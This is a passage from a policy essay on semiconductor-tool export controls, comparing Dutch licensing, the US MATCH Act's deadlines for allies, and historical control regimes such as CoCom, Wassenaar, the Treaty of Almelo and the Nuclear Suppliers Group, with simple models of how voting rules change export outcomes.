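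### Is national licensing enough?

The Dutch government argues that a licence requirement lets it stop dangerous sales without stopping harmless ones. Officials can examine the buyer and the intended use in advance, attach conditions, and withdraw a licence if foreign or security policy requires it. When the government extended the rules in 2024, it stressed that this was "not an export ban" (Government of the Netherlands, *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*, 2024). The small number of expected applications makes this approach more workable, because officials have time to look closely at each one.

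The Dutch also object to having another country decide for them. Sjoerdsma, the current trade minister, told Bloomberg in June 2026 that keeping sensitive technology out of harmful hands must happen "on a voluntary basis" (The Straits Times, *Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs targeting ASML sales*). Maros Sefcovic, the EU's trade commissioner, similarly said on 30 November that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" (The Straits Times, *EU urges US against move to restrict chip sales*). IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) adds the practical concern that a wider ban could speed up China's efforts to build its own machines.

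American supporters of tighter controls doubt that officials can reliably tell safe buyers from dangerous ones. Shell companies got around earlier American controls that targeted only the Chinese military, and CSIS sees the same risk in allied controls that do not cover all of China. Senator Pete Ricketts, the main sponsor of the MATCH Act, wants to end all Chinese access to chipmaking equipment. According to Digi24's *Europa, în fața unui nou conflict comercial cu SUA*, a Romanian report based on Politico, he ruled out changing the bill to protect European industry.

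The two governments disagree partly because an immersion scanner can print both 28-nanometre chips for cars and consumer electronics, about two-thirds of which China makes, and the AI processors that SMIC makes for Huawei. Industry insiders told Hindustan Times that when fabs make advanced chips on these older machines, only about 40% of the chips on a wafer are usable, compared with the usual 80%. Huawei still gets its processors, but the low yield makes production slow and expensive.

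A Dutch licensing official has to predict how a fab will use a machine for years after the sale. The growth in China's stock of machines supports the American complaint that current rules leave China with too much capacity, but it doesn't show that Dutch officials approved the wrong applications. SMIC may have bought the machines before the controls began, or chosen models that needed no licence at the time. Judging the officials' decisions would require a record of which machines each government approved, for which plants, and what those plants later made.

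## Pressing allies to align by law and deadline

In April 2026 members of Congress introduced the MATCH Act, which would give the Netherlands, Japan and other toolmaking countries a deadline to bring their export controls up to the American standard. If they missed it, the United States would apply its own rules to their machines. Since 2022 the United States had usually tightened its controls first and waited for allies to follow. ChinaTalk reports that Congress now thinks this grace period is over.

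### From listing the machines to controlling them

The two main texts are the US House committee version of 20 April and the Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), introduced on 13 April. Both follow the same sequence.

Officials from the Commerce and State departments first list the chokepoint equipment and the Chinese fabs that make advanced chips. Chokepoint equipment is roughly the tools that China cannot make in quantity to a comparable standard. The Senate text defines this more exactly, counting Chinese tools as an alternative only if their makers can meet 75% of demand in the countries of concern and chipmakers elsewhere would be at least as willing to use them as the market leader's tools.

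American diplomats start negotiating on the day the bill becomes law, without waiting for the lists. They ask each ally to presumptively deny licences to sell the listed equipment to any buyer in a country of concern. They also ask it to block shipments to the listed fabs of anything American law could reach, including parts, and to require licences for servicing machines there. Existing foreign-owned plants in China, such as Samsung's memory plant in Xi'an, are exempt. Under the Senate text, officials could take 60 days to prepare the lists, which might leave an ally only 90 days to write matching rules.

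At the deadline, the officials must tell Congress whether each ally has adopted the American measures or has others with the "same practical effect". Neither text defines that phrase, which leaves room for a government to comply without announcing a ban on China. The Dutch government, for example, could keep its published case-by-case policy and quietly refuse every sale that worried Washington. American officials could accept that as equivalent, but they would need to see how the Dutch had handled individual applications.

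If an ally falls short, Commerce extends American jurisdiction to its machines. It could apply American export rules to the finished machines directly, or control them through parts already subject to those rules. For example, it could let ASML's San Diego factory export light-source parts only if the scanners built with them did not go to China. The House text also suggests withdrawing allied countries' current licence exemptions. BIS would have to write to the chief executives of foreign toolmakers, explaining their new obligations and the penalties for ignoring them.

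Commerce may lift these controls once the ally has adopted matching ones. If officials later find that the ally has weakened its rules, Commerce must restore the American controls within 60 days of that finding. The House version counts laxer licensing as weakening, so keeping ASML's 1980i on the Dutch control list would no longer be enough to exempt it from American rules.

| | House committee text | Senate bill |
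|---|---|---|
| Lists of equipment and fabs | Within 90 days | Within 60 days |
| Account of the talks to Congress | Report within 120 days | Briefing within 90 days |
| Deadline for allies | 240 days | 150 days |
| One-time extension | Up to 60 days | Up to 90 days |
| Latest possible deadline | 300 days | 240 days |
| Finding on the allies | One certificate covering them all, or a list of those that fall short | A separate certificate for each country |
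| Chinese chipmakers covered by name | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC | The same three, Hua Hong and Huawei |
| Servicing at listed fabs | Licence required | Licence required, with a policy of refusal |
| Expiry | After five years | None |

To use the extension, officials must certify that the ally is taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards matching controls, and report what they have done to stop Chinese fabs from stockpiling in the meantime. The House text forbids them from using the extension to accept weaker allied rules.

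Even with an extension, the deadlines are short compared with how long the allies took last time. After the United States issued its rules in October 2022, Japan took 289 days to bring its own into force and the Netherlands took 329. Neither would have met the Senate's limit of 240 days, and only Japan would have met the House's 300. The allies should be faster this time, since they already have control lists to amend, but they would also have to change how they decide on licences.

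The House and Senate texts differ most in what happens if American officials do nothing. Under the House text, Commerce must extend its controls unless officials certify that every ally has complied, although the extension covers only the allies that officials list. Under the Senate text, officials must first certify that they have exhausted diplomacy with a particular country and that further delay would materially undermine national security. An administration that wanted to spare the Netherlands could decline to certify this. It would miss a legal deadline, but Congress might have trouble enforcing that deadline because courts tend to defer to the government on export controls.

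### Progress through Congress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version of the bill in the spring. By mid-July the bill's supporters had got it into a package of amendments to the Senate's annual defence bill, according to a news item posted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026). Democrats then voted against opening debate on the defence bill because they objected to its cost and opposed the Iran war.

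By 4 December 2026 the leaders of both chambers had agreed to attach the MATCH Act to the final defence bill. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval it needed, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Negotiators still had to publish the bill's final text and both chambers had to pass it, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

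People familiar with the negotiations told Eastland that the MATCH Act had changed little, except that toolmakers would need American permission to service restricted machines instead of facing an outright ban. This is closer to the House text than to the Senate's policy of refusal. The concession may be smaller than it sounds, because the House text requires officials to certify that they review servicing applications "under the same standard", apparently the presumption of denial that applies to sales. Whether that clause survives matters more to ASML than the change from a ban to a licence.

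It is also unclear which deadline will survive. Most press reports cite the Senate's 150-day deadline for allies, but Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* cites eight months, which fits the House's 240 days.

### The case for a deadline

The sponsors mainly complain that American firms face limits their rivals do not. ChinaTalk explains that KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials may not service machines in advanced Chinese fabs, while ASML and Tokyo Electron still can. Senator Ricketts warns that American toolmakers are also losing Chinese sales to allied competitors. If he is right, the controls cost American firms sales, and allied firms partly undo the controls' effect.

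The House China committee's investigators found that five leading American, Dutch and Japanese suppliers sold $26.2 billion of equipment to Chinese state-owned enterprises in 2024, up from $9.5 billion in 2022. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, a pseudonymous opinion piece by amuse on X, opposes the MATCH Act but accepts these figures as grounds for tougher action. The figures show that existing controls left a great deal of trade untouched. But they combine American and foreign suppliers' sales, so they don't show how much business moved from American suppliers to their foreign rivals.

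Supporters also want to stop Chinese companies from buying tools for an older plant and later moving them to an advanced one. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026), the bill would therefore cover whole companies and their affiliates as well as individual fabs. Commerce now has to assess each affiliate of a listed company separately. Under the original bill, a new SMIC subsidiary would come under the controls automatically, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*.

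A statute would also constrain the president, who could no longer relax the listed tool controls in return for a Chinese concession, as he did with controls on design software in 2025. The House version would expire after five years, so ChinaTalk's expectation that the controls will become "almost immutable" is too strong for that version, and a later Congress could repeal either version. Still, a Dutch or Japanese minister who fears that Washington will strike its own deal with Beijing has some reason to welcome a law that makes such a deal harder.

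Amuse on X considers that loss of freedom the bill's central defect. Suppose the Dutch prime minister offered to stop servicing the best scanners at several advanced Chinese plants at once, share intelligence on buyers and let American officials verify the results, in return for keeping case-by-case licensing for some older factories. A president might reasonably prefer this to a wider ban that took longer to have an effect, but under the MATCH Act he could accept it only if it met the statutory test. If the Dutch know that Washington can accept nothing less than equivalent controls, they have less reason to prepare such an offer and more reason to lobby Congress.

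The same rigidity can also help a negotiator, because an ally that knows the president can settle for less will usually offer less. A deadline the president cannot waive may therefore bring a better first offer. Which effect is stronger depends on whether the Dutch believe the administration would carry out the threat, and they have already suggested that it does not have to.

### Objections in Europe and Japan's position

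UA.News' *Netherlands rejects US attempt to restrict ASML sales to China* reports that the Dutch government insists that export controls are its own responsibility, and that a foreign ministry spokesperson told Politico the bill's main problem is its extraterritorial reach. Prime Minister Rob Jetten plans to raise the bill with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. According to The Straits Times, Trade Minister Sjoerdsma hopes the administration will not implement the bill if Congress passes it, and told reporters that this was "a choice that the administration can make". The Senate text gives the administration more room to make that choice than the House text does.

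EU trade ministers discussed the dispute on 30 November, with US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer joining by video. Sefcovic, the EU trade commissioner, said the EU and its member states already had effective controls that prevented any leaks. His claim is hard to reconcile with the growth in China's stock of DUV machines, unless he meant illegal sales. Greer agreed to keep talking but stressed that the initiative came from Congress, according to UA.News' *EU backs Netherlands in ASML dispute with US*.

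France and Ireland supported the Netherlands at the meeting. Nicolas Forissier, the French trade minister, said that the EU would "have a response" if the law affected companies such as ASML, but he was in no hurry to take a position while Congress was still considering the bill. Poland's deputy economy minister, Michał Baranowski, urged the EU and the United States to cooperate on China and stop threatening each other, a position noticeably different from the Dutch one.

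Germany has an industrial interest because Zeiss would lose optics orders if ASML sold fewer scanners. Bernd Lange, a German member of the European Parliament, and his Dutch colleague Bart Groothuis argue that selective enforcement could erode European trust in American leadership on technology. Critics point out that Nvidia may still sell some advanced AI chips to China while Washington restricts ASML's older machines, IO+ reports. Another measure in the defence package, the AI Overwatch Act, would partly address this criticism by stopping sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, though officials could still license the less powerful H200.

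Japan would have different rules to change. It already controls exports of every immersion scanner, but reportedly without a presumption of denial, and Tokyo Electron may service its machines in advanced Chinese fabs. Washington would expect changes on both points, at least in practice. Tokyo Electron also earns a larger share of its revenue in China than ASML does, according to Hindustan Times. If Japan changed its rules to meet an American deadline, its government would find it much harder to deny that it was following the United States.

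### European laws against outside pressure

The EU already has a law against extraterritorial rules, the Blocking Statute of 1996, which it adopted in response to American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. The statute forbids European companies to comply with the foreign laws listed in its annex. It also prevents European courts from enforcing foreign judgments based on those laws and lets companies sue to recover their losses. The European Commission can allow a company to comply with the foreign laws if refusing would seriously damage the company's interests or the EU's.

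The EU would first have to add the MATCH Act to the annex. ASML would then face conflicting legal demands, with Washington forbidding a sale and Brussels forbidding ASML to refuse it because of the American ban. ASML could still turn down a Chinese customer on commercial grounds, and outsiders would struggle to prove that American law was the real motive. It would also need a Dutch export licence to sell any listed scanner.

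Even if ASML defied Washington, the statute could not make American suppliers deliver their parts. When the United States reinstated its sanctions on Iran in 2018, the EU added them to the statute's annex, but large European companies such as Total still left Iran because they had too much to lose in the United States. ASML depends on both American components and American customers, so it would probably ask the Commission for an exemption from the statute.

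A newer law, the Anti-Coercion Instrument of 2023, targets the foreign government and leaves the European company out of the conflict. It lets the EU respond with measures such as tariffs or limits on public contracts when another country uses trade or investment restrictions to force a policy choice on the EU or a member state. The MATCH Act fits that description well, since its purpose is to make other governments adopt particular controls. But a qualified majority of member states would have to agree that the United States was using coercion, and Poland's comments suggest some would hesitate to escalate the dispute.

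The allies could also avoid the conflict by tightening their own licensing just enough to satisfy American officials. The Netherlands would then keep control of ASML's licences, as it did through the 2024 change, and the bill's sponsors would get most of what they want.

### Can a control adopted under threat be multilateral?

If the allies met the deadline, their controls would fit the weak reading of "multilateral" better than the 2023 arrangement does. Several governments would restrict the same tools and treat applications similarly, so Chinese fabs would find fewer gaps between national rules.

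It would fail the strong reading. Dutch and Japanese officials would write the rules and issue the licences, but Congress would set the standard and American officials would judge whether the allies met it. The allies could not vote on the list of machines or appeal a finding that their controls fell short. Only the United States could use the clause on reimposing controls, so the allies could not reimpose anything on American toolmakers if Washington relaxed its rules.

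The bill would still make it harder for every government involved to loosen its controls. An ally that did so would trigger the American rules, and an American president would need Congress to change the law. This check would be stronger than any in the present arrangement, but one country's legislature would control it.

Under the House text, the MATCH Act would lapse after five years, and allies that had complied only because of its threat could then drop their rules together. Until then, the threat would push allies to act as a bloc. That makes sales harder when suppliers in different countries compete, but not when each country holds an essential part. The act would therefore help most with tools that several countries make, such as etchers, and add little for EUV, where the Netherlands already refuses sales to China.

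Supporters of pressure can reply that coordination often needs a leader. Bloomberg News' *Dutch Minister Says US Can’t Dictate Approach to China Exports* (2022) reported that in November 2022 Schreinemacher, then the Dutch trade minister, declined to copy the American measures but expected the Netherlands to introduce some controls of its own. Asia Financial's *Netherlands to Consult Japan, Taiwan on US-China Chip Curbs* reported that in January 2023 she still said the Dutch would not simply "sign on the dotted line". The three governments reached their arrangement later that month, so the Dutch were willing to act despite their public resistance.

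Schreinemacher also wanted to be sure that if the Netherlands listed a technology, other countries would do the same. A supplier government may be willing to restrict sales alongside its competitors but unwilling to go first. A country strong enough to press all the supplier governments at once can help each of them adopt restrictions it already partly wanted.

This is a good argument for pressure, but a weaker one for the MATCH Act. In 2023 the Dutch government could choose the overlay limit, the starting date and its licensing policy. Those choices produced the unevenness that the sponsors complain about, but they also gave Dutch ministers a policy they could defend at home as their own. The MATCH Act would leave them far less to decide. The Senate text calls a diplomatic agreement, with positive incentives, the "best and most sustainable path to alignment", yet neither version offers the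 allies a specific incentive, and officials need only assess which incentives might help.

Congress could press allies to join but let the supplier governments decide together whether a country's controls had the same practical effect. It could also allow the allies to suspend their own restrictions if American licensing became lax. Neither text does this. The United States would have less control over the outcome, and a joint decision would probably take longer, giving Chinese fabs more time to buy.

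## Choosing the rule by which governments decide

Even if every ally met the MATCH Act's deadline, Congress would still have set the standard. Governments that want to set it together need a rule for deciding which machines go on a common list and whether a particular sale may go ahead. Governments have tried several such rules since 1949, for goods as different as milling machines and uranium centrifuges. The choice of rule can determine whether a sale goes ahead, even if the governments and their opinions stay the same.

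### One application under six rules

Suppose firms in five countries, A to E, make competing versions of an etching machine, and a Chinese fab wants to buy one. The governments of A, B and C would refuse the sale, while those of D and E would approve it. When A refuses its firm a licence, the fab orders from D's firm instead.

Under national discretion, each government decides on its own firms' applications. D approves, so A's refusal has only moved the sale to another seller.

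A no-undercut rule makes D take account of A's refusal. The mild form requires D to consult A but lets it approve anyway, while the binding form requires D to refuse too. Under either form, if the fab had gone to D first, there would have been no refusal on record, and D could have approved at once.

The governments might instead require unanimity to put a machine on the common list, and leave licensing to each country. D or E could then keep the etching machine off the list, in which case D's firm might not need a licence. If the machine is already listed, D can grant the licence on its own.

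If the governments require unanimity to approve a sale, D has to put the application to the other four, and A's objection is enough to stop it. Under majority vote the sale fails by three to two, but it would go ahead if C changed its vote. The governments would also have to decide whether a majority can only forbid sales or can also order a reluctant member to license one. Few governments would accept such an order.

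Finally, the governments could agree on criteria in advance and let a joint body apply them. If the criteria rule out any plant making logic chips at 16 nanometres or below, the result depends on what this plant makes, not on how the governments are split.

| Rule | Result for this application | Can one government stop the sale alone? | Can one government release it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| National discretion | Goes ahead | No | Yes |
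| No-undercut, consultation only | Probably goes ahead after a delay | No | Yes, after consulting |
| No-undercut, binding | Refused | Yes, if it refuses first | Only if nobody has refused yet |
| Unanimity to list | Goes ahead | No | Yes |
| Unanimity to approve | Refused | Yes | No |
| Majority vote | Refused, three to two | No | No |
| Joint body | Depends on the criteria | No | No |

Under the strong reading of "multilateral", no government can tighten or loosen a control alone. Only majority voting and a joint body fully meet this standard, but a government may then lose a vote on what it regards as its own security. None of the international arrangements described below decides on exports by majority vote.

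The rule also matters when nobody knows the votes in advance. If each government refuses with probability 0.6, independently of the others, and the fab can try all five, the probability that the sale fails is:

National discretion: 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08

Majority vote: 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

Unanimity to approve: 1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.99

Unanimous approval thus gives countries with competing machines the blocking power they would have if each made an essential part.

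### CoCom, 1949 to 1994

CoCom, the Cold War committee that restricted exports to the Soviet bloc, came closest to applying a rule of unanimous approval to a wide range of industrial goods. Its members were the United States, Japan and most of NATO. Spain joined in 1985 and Australia in 1989, bringing the membership to 17. CoCom had no treaty. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) describes it as a gentlemen's agreement, which suited governments that wanted to play down their discrimination against Soviet trade.

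Delegates met regularly in Paris to negotiate lists of restricted goods, including computers, telecommunications systems and metalworking machinery. Each member could veto changes to the lists and applied the agreed versions through its own law. Decisions took effect for all members at the same time, unlike those under the 2023 arrangement on chip tools.

A member that wanted to sell a listed item could ask the others for an exception. It had to show that the item had lost its military importance or was unlikely to reach a military user. For less sensitive goods, members could approve sales themselves and report them to the committee.

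During the détente of the 1970s, exceptions ran into the thousands each year, even though any member government could veto them. The United States was among those asking. For example, the Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably helped the Soviet Union improve its missile guidance. As the United States asked for more exceptions, the other governments did too. A government has good reason not to veto its partners' sales if it expects to need their consent for its own soon.

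CoCom's members also disagreed about how much to restrict. In 1952 they set up a separate committee for China, CHINCOM, with tighter controls than those on the Soviet bloc. It lasted only until 1957, because Britain, France and the United States wanted different levels of strictness, as Fischer recounts.

Lind and Mastanduno give three reasons why the restrictions tended to grow: civilian technology became more useful to armed forces, American presidents used export controls to punish Soviet behaviour, and members of Congress attacked officials who approved any exports. In the late 1970s the US Defense Department listed critical technologies in 15 broad areas and pressed CoCom to restrict know-how as well as products. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States urged its partners to tighten controls on personal computers, which were soon sold in ordinary shops. A rule that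 requires unanimity for every change makes it as hard to remove an outdated item as to add a new one.

### The Toshiba-Kongsberg sale

In 1987, American investigators uncovered the best-known breach of CoCom's rules. Toshiba Machine of Japan and the state-owned Norwegian company Kongsberg had supplied the Soviet Union with advanced computer-controlled milling equipment. A shipyard in Leningrad used it to make quieter submarine propellers, which made the submarines harder for NATO to track.

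Toshiba Machine had turned down earlier Soviet requests. According to Lind and Mastanduno, it reconsidered after learning that French firms were selling similar machines in breach of the same rules. The French government defended the sales by saying that the machines only slightly exceeded CoCom's limits, and that CoCom didn't work very well anyway.

CoCom could not impose penalties, so the United States imposed its own. In the trade act of 1988, Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading subsidiary for three years and barred their parent companies from US government contracts for the same period. Japan prosecuted Toshiba Machine employees and toughened its export law.

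A different voting rule would not have prevented the sale, because CoCom's members never voted on it. Toshiba Machine had told the Japanese authorities that it was exporting a simpler model. The French sales were a separate problem, because one member's undetected or tolerated breach gave a competing firm in another member country a reason to cheat. A joint control on chip tools would therefore need a way to check what firms ship, as well as a rule for approving exports.

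The United States also tried to go beyond what its partners had agreed. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the United States applied its sanctions to European companies supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told their firms to ignore the American rules and fulfil their contracts.

### Did CoCom work?

Lind and Mastanduno conclude that CoCom failed if its purpose was to stop the Soviet Union from becoming a military rival. Their verdict is less clear if its purpose was to preserve the West's technological lead. They cite Philip Hanson's study of Soviet technology imports, which found that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development. Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Pentagon's export control work, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years.

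Much technology also got past the controls. American and West German firms helped build the Soviet Union's most advanced chip plant, and by the early 1980s about a thousand KGB agents worldwide were trying to obtain foreign technology. The Pentagon calculated that this effort had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. Its officials wanted tighter controls, so they had an interest in a high estimate of the damage.

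Lind and Mastanduno think the Soviet Union was held back most by its own economy. Managers had quotas to meet and little reason to risk new methods, so stolen technology spread slowly between factories. They consider China much better at absorbing what it obtains. CoCom is therefore a poor guide to how far a joint control would slow China, but a better guide to how allies behave when they have to agree on controls year after year.

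### Wassenaar and the Russian veto

CoCom's members began negotiating a successor in November 1993 and reached agreement in December 1995, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*. They wanted to remove obstacles to Russia's access to high technology, so they included Russia, which had been the main target of the old controls. Wassenaar requires consensus to change its lists but leaves licensing to each member, so government D in the five-government example could sell the machine whether or not it was listed.

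Wassenaar has a mild version of the no-undercut idea. For its more sensitive dual-use items, a member that approves a sale another member recently refused is supposed to notify the rest within 60 days. Because this notice comes after the approval, the government that refused can object only once the sale has been approved.

Since 2022 Russia has blocked controls on emerging technologies in the Wassenaar Arrangement. Weinstein's *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2022) explains that the other members cannot expel Russia, because that would also take consensus. In early 2024 American and European officials discussed excluding Russia or carrying on without it, according to WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia's exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024). The Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) still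 lists Russia among its 42 members.

The arrangement still works to some extent. According to the same statement, members updated entries for lasers, imaging sensors and ceramic composites, and removed certain temperature sensors and underwater cameras and lights. But many of the regimes' recent changes loosen controls. For instance, the threshold for one common type of industrial laser rose from 1 to 2 kilowatts. Members agree more easily to drop an old restriction than to add one that might hurt Russia.

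SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, reports that a growing number of like-minded states and the EU have bypassed the veto by putting the blocked items on their own control lists. The matching American, Dutch and Japanese controls of September 2024 were part of this trend.

In the EU, controls began with separate national lists. The first official compilation, in 2023, contained Dutch and Spanish entries covering some chipmaking and quantum equipment, according to VATupdate's *Trade controls the European Commission publishes a summary of national control lists* (2023). Once the Commission publishes such entries, other member states may require licences for the same items, as Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) explains. Germany could therefore choose whether to require an export licence for a Dutch-listed scanner, such as ASML's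 1980i, that a trader had moved to Germany.

The EU has since found a way to add blocked items to its common list. The law lets the Commission amend that list to reflect commitments that member states have accepted as members of the international regimes. Those commitments normally come from consensus decisions, but in May 2025 all 27 member states told the Commission that they had accepted further commitments of their own, and the Commission treated these as sufficient grounds to amend the list. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, could each have objected.

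They used the same route again in 2026. National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026) describes the new entries, which took effect on 20 November. They include tools for coating and developing EUV photoresist, equipment for inspecting EUV masks, and some machines that clean wafers one at a time. They also cover more data-centre chips, using a measure of computing power for the size of the chip:

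performance density = total processing performance / area of the logic dies

Chips with a processing score of 6,000 or more already needed a licence. A data-centre chip scoring at least 1,600 but below 6,000 now needs one too if its density is 5.92 or more. A 500-square-millimetre chip with a score of 3,000 has a density of 6 and needs a licence, while a 600-square-millimetre chip with the same score has a density of 5 and does not.

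Norway, though outside the EU, copies this list into its own law and should adopt the new entries too, according to Mondaq's *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2026).

In effect, the EU has moved the decision from 42 governments to 27 while still requiring unanimity. No member state alone can remove an entry from the common list. Each member state still makes its own licensing decisions, so the gain is more in setting which items need a licence than in deciding which applications are approved.

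### The Treaty of Almelo

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands chose much tighter joint control for gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to enrich it. Enriched uranium can fuel power stations or, at higher concentrations, be used in nuclear weapons. The three countries signed the Treaty of Almelo in March 1970, and it took effect in July 1971. The text is in the UK government's *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (1971).

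A Joint Committee supervises the technology. Each government has one representative and one vote, and every decision must be unanimous. The committee must approve any export of centrifuge equipment or materials from the three countries, any transfer of the technical information and any licence to use it abroad. It can also issue binding directives to the joint companies. If the invented application came before such a committee, any one government could block it.

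The treaty also deals with weaknesses that a veto alone would leave open:

- No government may exploit the process commercially outside the partnership, so none can set up a rival supplier with easier rules.
- Each country has the right to an equal stake in the joint companies, so all can share in the profits of the trade they restrict.
- The joint companies must do their best to meet orders from customers in all three countries, which makes it harder for one partner to starve another of supplies.
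- A government may leave only after the treaty has been in force for ten years, and must give one year's notice.

The governments can refer a dispute over the treaty's meaning to three arbitrators, who decide by majority, but any government can block this on security grounds. The Dutch treaty database entry, *Agreement between the Kingdom of the Netherlands, the Federal Republic of Germany*, lists no withdrawal by any of the three. France gained access to the technology through a 2005 treaty that covered both the French company Areva and Urenco, the joint company set up under the Almelo treaty.

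This is the closest real example of the strong reading of "multilateral", because no government can release the technology alone, although any one of them can block an export. The committee's veto did not prevent theft, however. In the 1970s the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from a Dutch contractor and used them in Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme.

### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

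The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) relies on consultation. It began in 1975, after India tested a nuclear device, and now has 48 participating governments, including Russia and China. According to its own account in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), the NSG adopts its guidelines by consensus, the guidelines are not legally binding, and the group does not decide collectively on licence applications.

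The Nuclear Suppliers Group's no-undercut practice dates from 1992 and covers dual-use goods. A government that refuses an export notifies the other members. Any member that receives an application for the same kind of transfer must consult the government that refused before approving it. It can still approve the export, but it will know why its partner objected and will have to defend its decision. This consultation happens while the sale can still be stopped, whereas Wassenaar members give notice only after the fact.

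The group took a long time to reach this point. It was inactive from 1978 to 1991, and Stewart (2025) argues in *Finally a functional regime*, based on newly released archives, that it was incomplete until the 1990s.

The NSG has also loosened its rules by consensus. In 1992 it decided that countries not recognised as nuclear-weapon states could receive major nuclear exports only if all their nuclear activities were under international inspection. India did not meet that condition. After the United States and India announced plans for nuclear cooperation in 2005, the group considered the question until 2008, when it agreed to allow exports to India's inspected civilian plants. The United States needed the other members' consent for this change, whereas it could allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China without such consent.

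### What would carry over to chip tools

A committee on the Almelo model would suit EUV lithography best, because no rival maker could undercut its decisions. Germany would gain a legal say over finished scanners, and a future Dutch government could not resume sales alone. The Dutch government expected so few applications for older immersion scanners that a committee could probably handle those too.

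Other parts of Almelo would be much harder to copy. Its three governments set up joint companies around a young technology and could decide who owned them, whereas ASML is already an established private company. Governments today could agree not to support a rival EUV maker, but such a promise would be pointless for etching machines, which Chinese firms already make.

For etching and deposition tools, where several countries' firms compete, a no-undercut rule is more practical. It addresses backfilling because a refusal in one country would at least delay the same sale by a firm in another. It would also bind the United States. If the Dutch government refused to export a deposition tool, American officials would have to consult the Dutch before licensing an American version.

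The NSG's rule works partly because its members agree on what they are trying to prevent. They have refused few parties to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, and almost all their refusals have involved countries with nuclear programmes outside international inspection. The governments that control chip tools have no comparable shared test, and their licensing policies differ.

Under a binding no-undercut rule, one blanket American refusal could commit every partner to the American policy, so the strictest government would in practice decide for all. Consultation without a binding duty would avoid this, but would let a determined partner approve every sale. As a compromise, a refusal could be binding only if the refusing government had examined the particular plant and shared its evidence. Lithography would need separate treatment in any case, because American firms make no competing scanners,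 so the United States would rarely have a refusal of its own to notify.

### Proposals for a new regime

In 2022 Weinstein, then at CSET, proposed a new regime for "techno-democracies", building on the 38 governments that had coordinated controls on Russia after it invaded Ukraine. It would include Taiwan, which is not in Wassenaar, and would cover economic security and human rights as well as weapons. She suggested starting with a common statement of controls, followed by a charter. She warned that governments were unlikely to treat China as they had treated Russia unless China invaded Taiwan.

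Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango* proposes something narrower, a "CoCom 2.0" for chipmaking equipment. The first members would be the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan. The legal starting point would be the STRIDE Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in April 2026. The bill would require the US secretary of state to work with allies on shared objectives for the whole chip supply chain, including photoresist and specialty gases.

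The article proposes offering trade agreements to allies that cooperate and using the MATCH Act against those that hold out. It cites as precedent the Battle Act of 1951, under which the United States threatened to end aid to countries that let controlled goods reach the Soviet bloc. It also cites a trade agreement that requires Taiwan to write the American foreign direct product rule into its own law. This would align Taiwan's controls with Washington's, but the agreement gives Taiwan no vote on what the rule covers.

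Just Security blames Wassenaar's failure on its consensus process as well as on obstructive members. CoCom also required unanimity, yet it agreed on new controls for decades. The bigger difference is who holds the vetoes. If each government independently has a 95% chance of accepting a new entry, the chance that all accept it is about 12% for Wassenaar's 42 members and about 74% for a group of six. One member determined to refuse reduces the chance to zero in either group.

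Lind and Mastanduno advise against reviving CoCom at all. Trade with the Warsaw Pact never exceeded about 10% of CoCom members' total trade, while China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. A formal regime would make these governments appear to choose sides. If South Korea declined to join, the United States might punish it and damage the alliance. Lind and Mastanduno also expect a broader mandate to weaken agreement, because partners that support limits on military technology may not support controls meant to protect industry.

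These are good reasons not to found a large organisation directed at China, but they count for less against a small committee that covers a few kinds of machine. Such a committee could define its task by what a plant makes, without naming a country, as Japan's rules already do. Lind and Mastanduno themselves point out that, without an institution, American officials now negotiate with one government at a time, and Chinese firms stockpile during the delays.

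Just Security argues that the allies would be exercising their sovereignty by joining a common regime, while the Dutch government sees the MATCH Act as an infringement of its sovereignty. Whether a new regime would be an exercise or an infringement of sovereignty would depend largely on its voting rules, which the article doesn't specify. The Dutch government would give up some freedom by joining. It would gain influence over American controls in return if it could vote on the list, but nothing comparable if it merely adopted the American list.

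The members would also need a rule for removing items, or the list would grow as CoCom's did. Each entry could expire after three years unless a majority renewed it. Under such a rule, CoCom's members might have removed controls on personal computers sooner. No single government could keep an obsolete control or end a useful one, and officials would regularly have to explain why a machine still belonged on the list.

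## Covering installed machines, parts and diversion

A rule on machine exports applies only to machines that have not yet shipped. A scanner already in a Chinese fab could keep working for up to 30 years with regular maintenance, according to CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025). After the sale, supplier governments can act only if their laws cover the spare parts, software and engineers needed to maintain the machine.

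### Counting the machines

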